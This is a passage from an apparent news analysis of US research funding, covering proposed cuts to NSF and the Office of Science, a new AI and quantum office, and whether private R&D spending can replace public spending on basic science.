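The objection Navin Girishankar raised with Axios in June is about the four-decade decline in public research spending. He presumably means spending as a share of the economy, because the government spends more dollars on research now than it did in the 1980s.

Gil largely agreed, since he had asked in June for more science funding in general. But he serves an administration that asked Congress for less. It proposed cutting NSF and the Office of Science by a combined $5.9 billion or so. Even with the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office, the three budgets together would have fallen by $4.7 billion. In July, lawmakers questioned Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the cuts, according to Kovac.

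The administration also answers that companies now pay for most American research. If private spending grows fast enough, total research can grow even as the government funds less of it. Girishankar's objection therefore depends on whether public money supports work that companies would not. It often does, as with the Protein Data Bank, and few companies would pay to measure rare nuclear decays for a decade.
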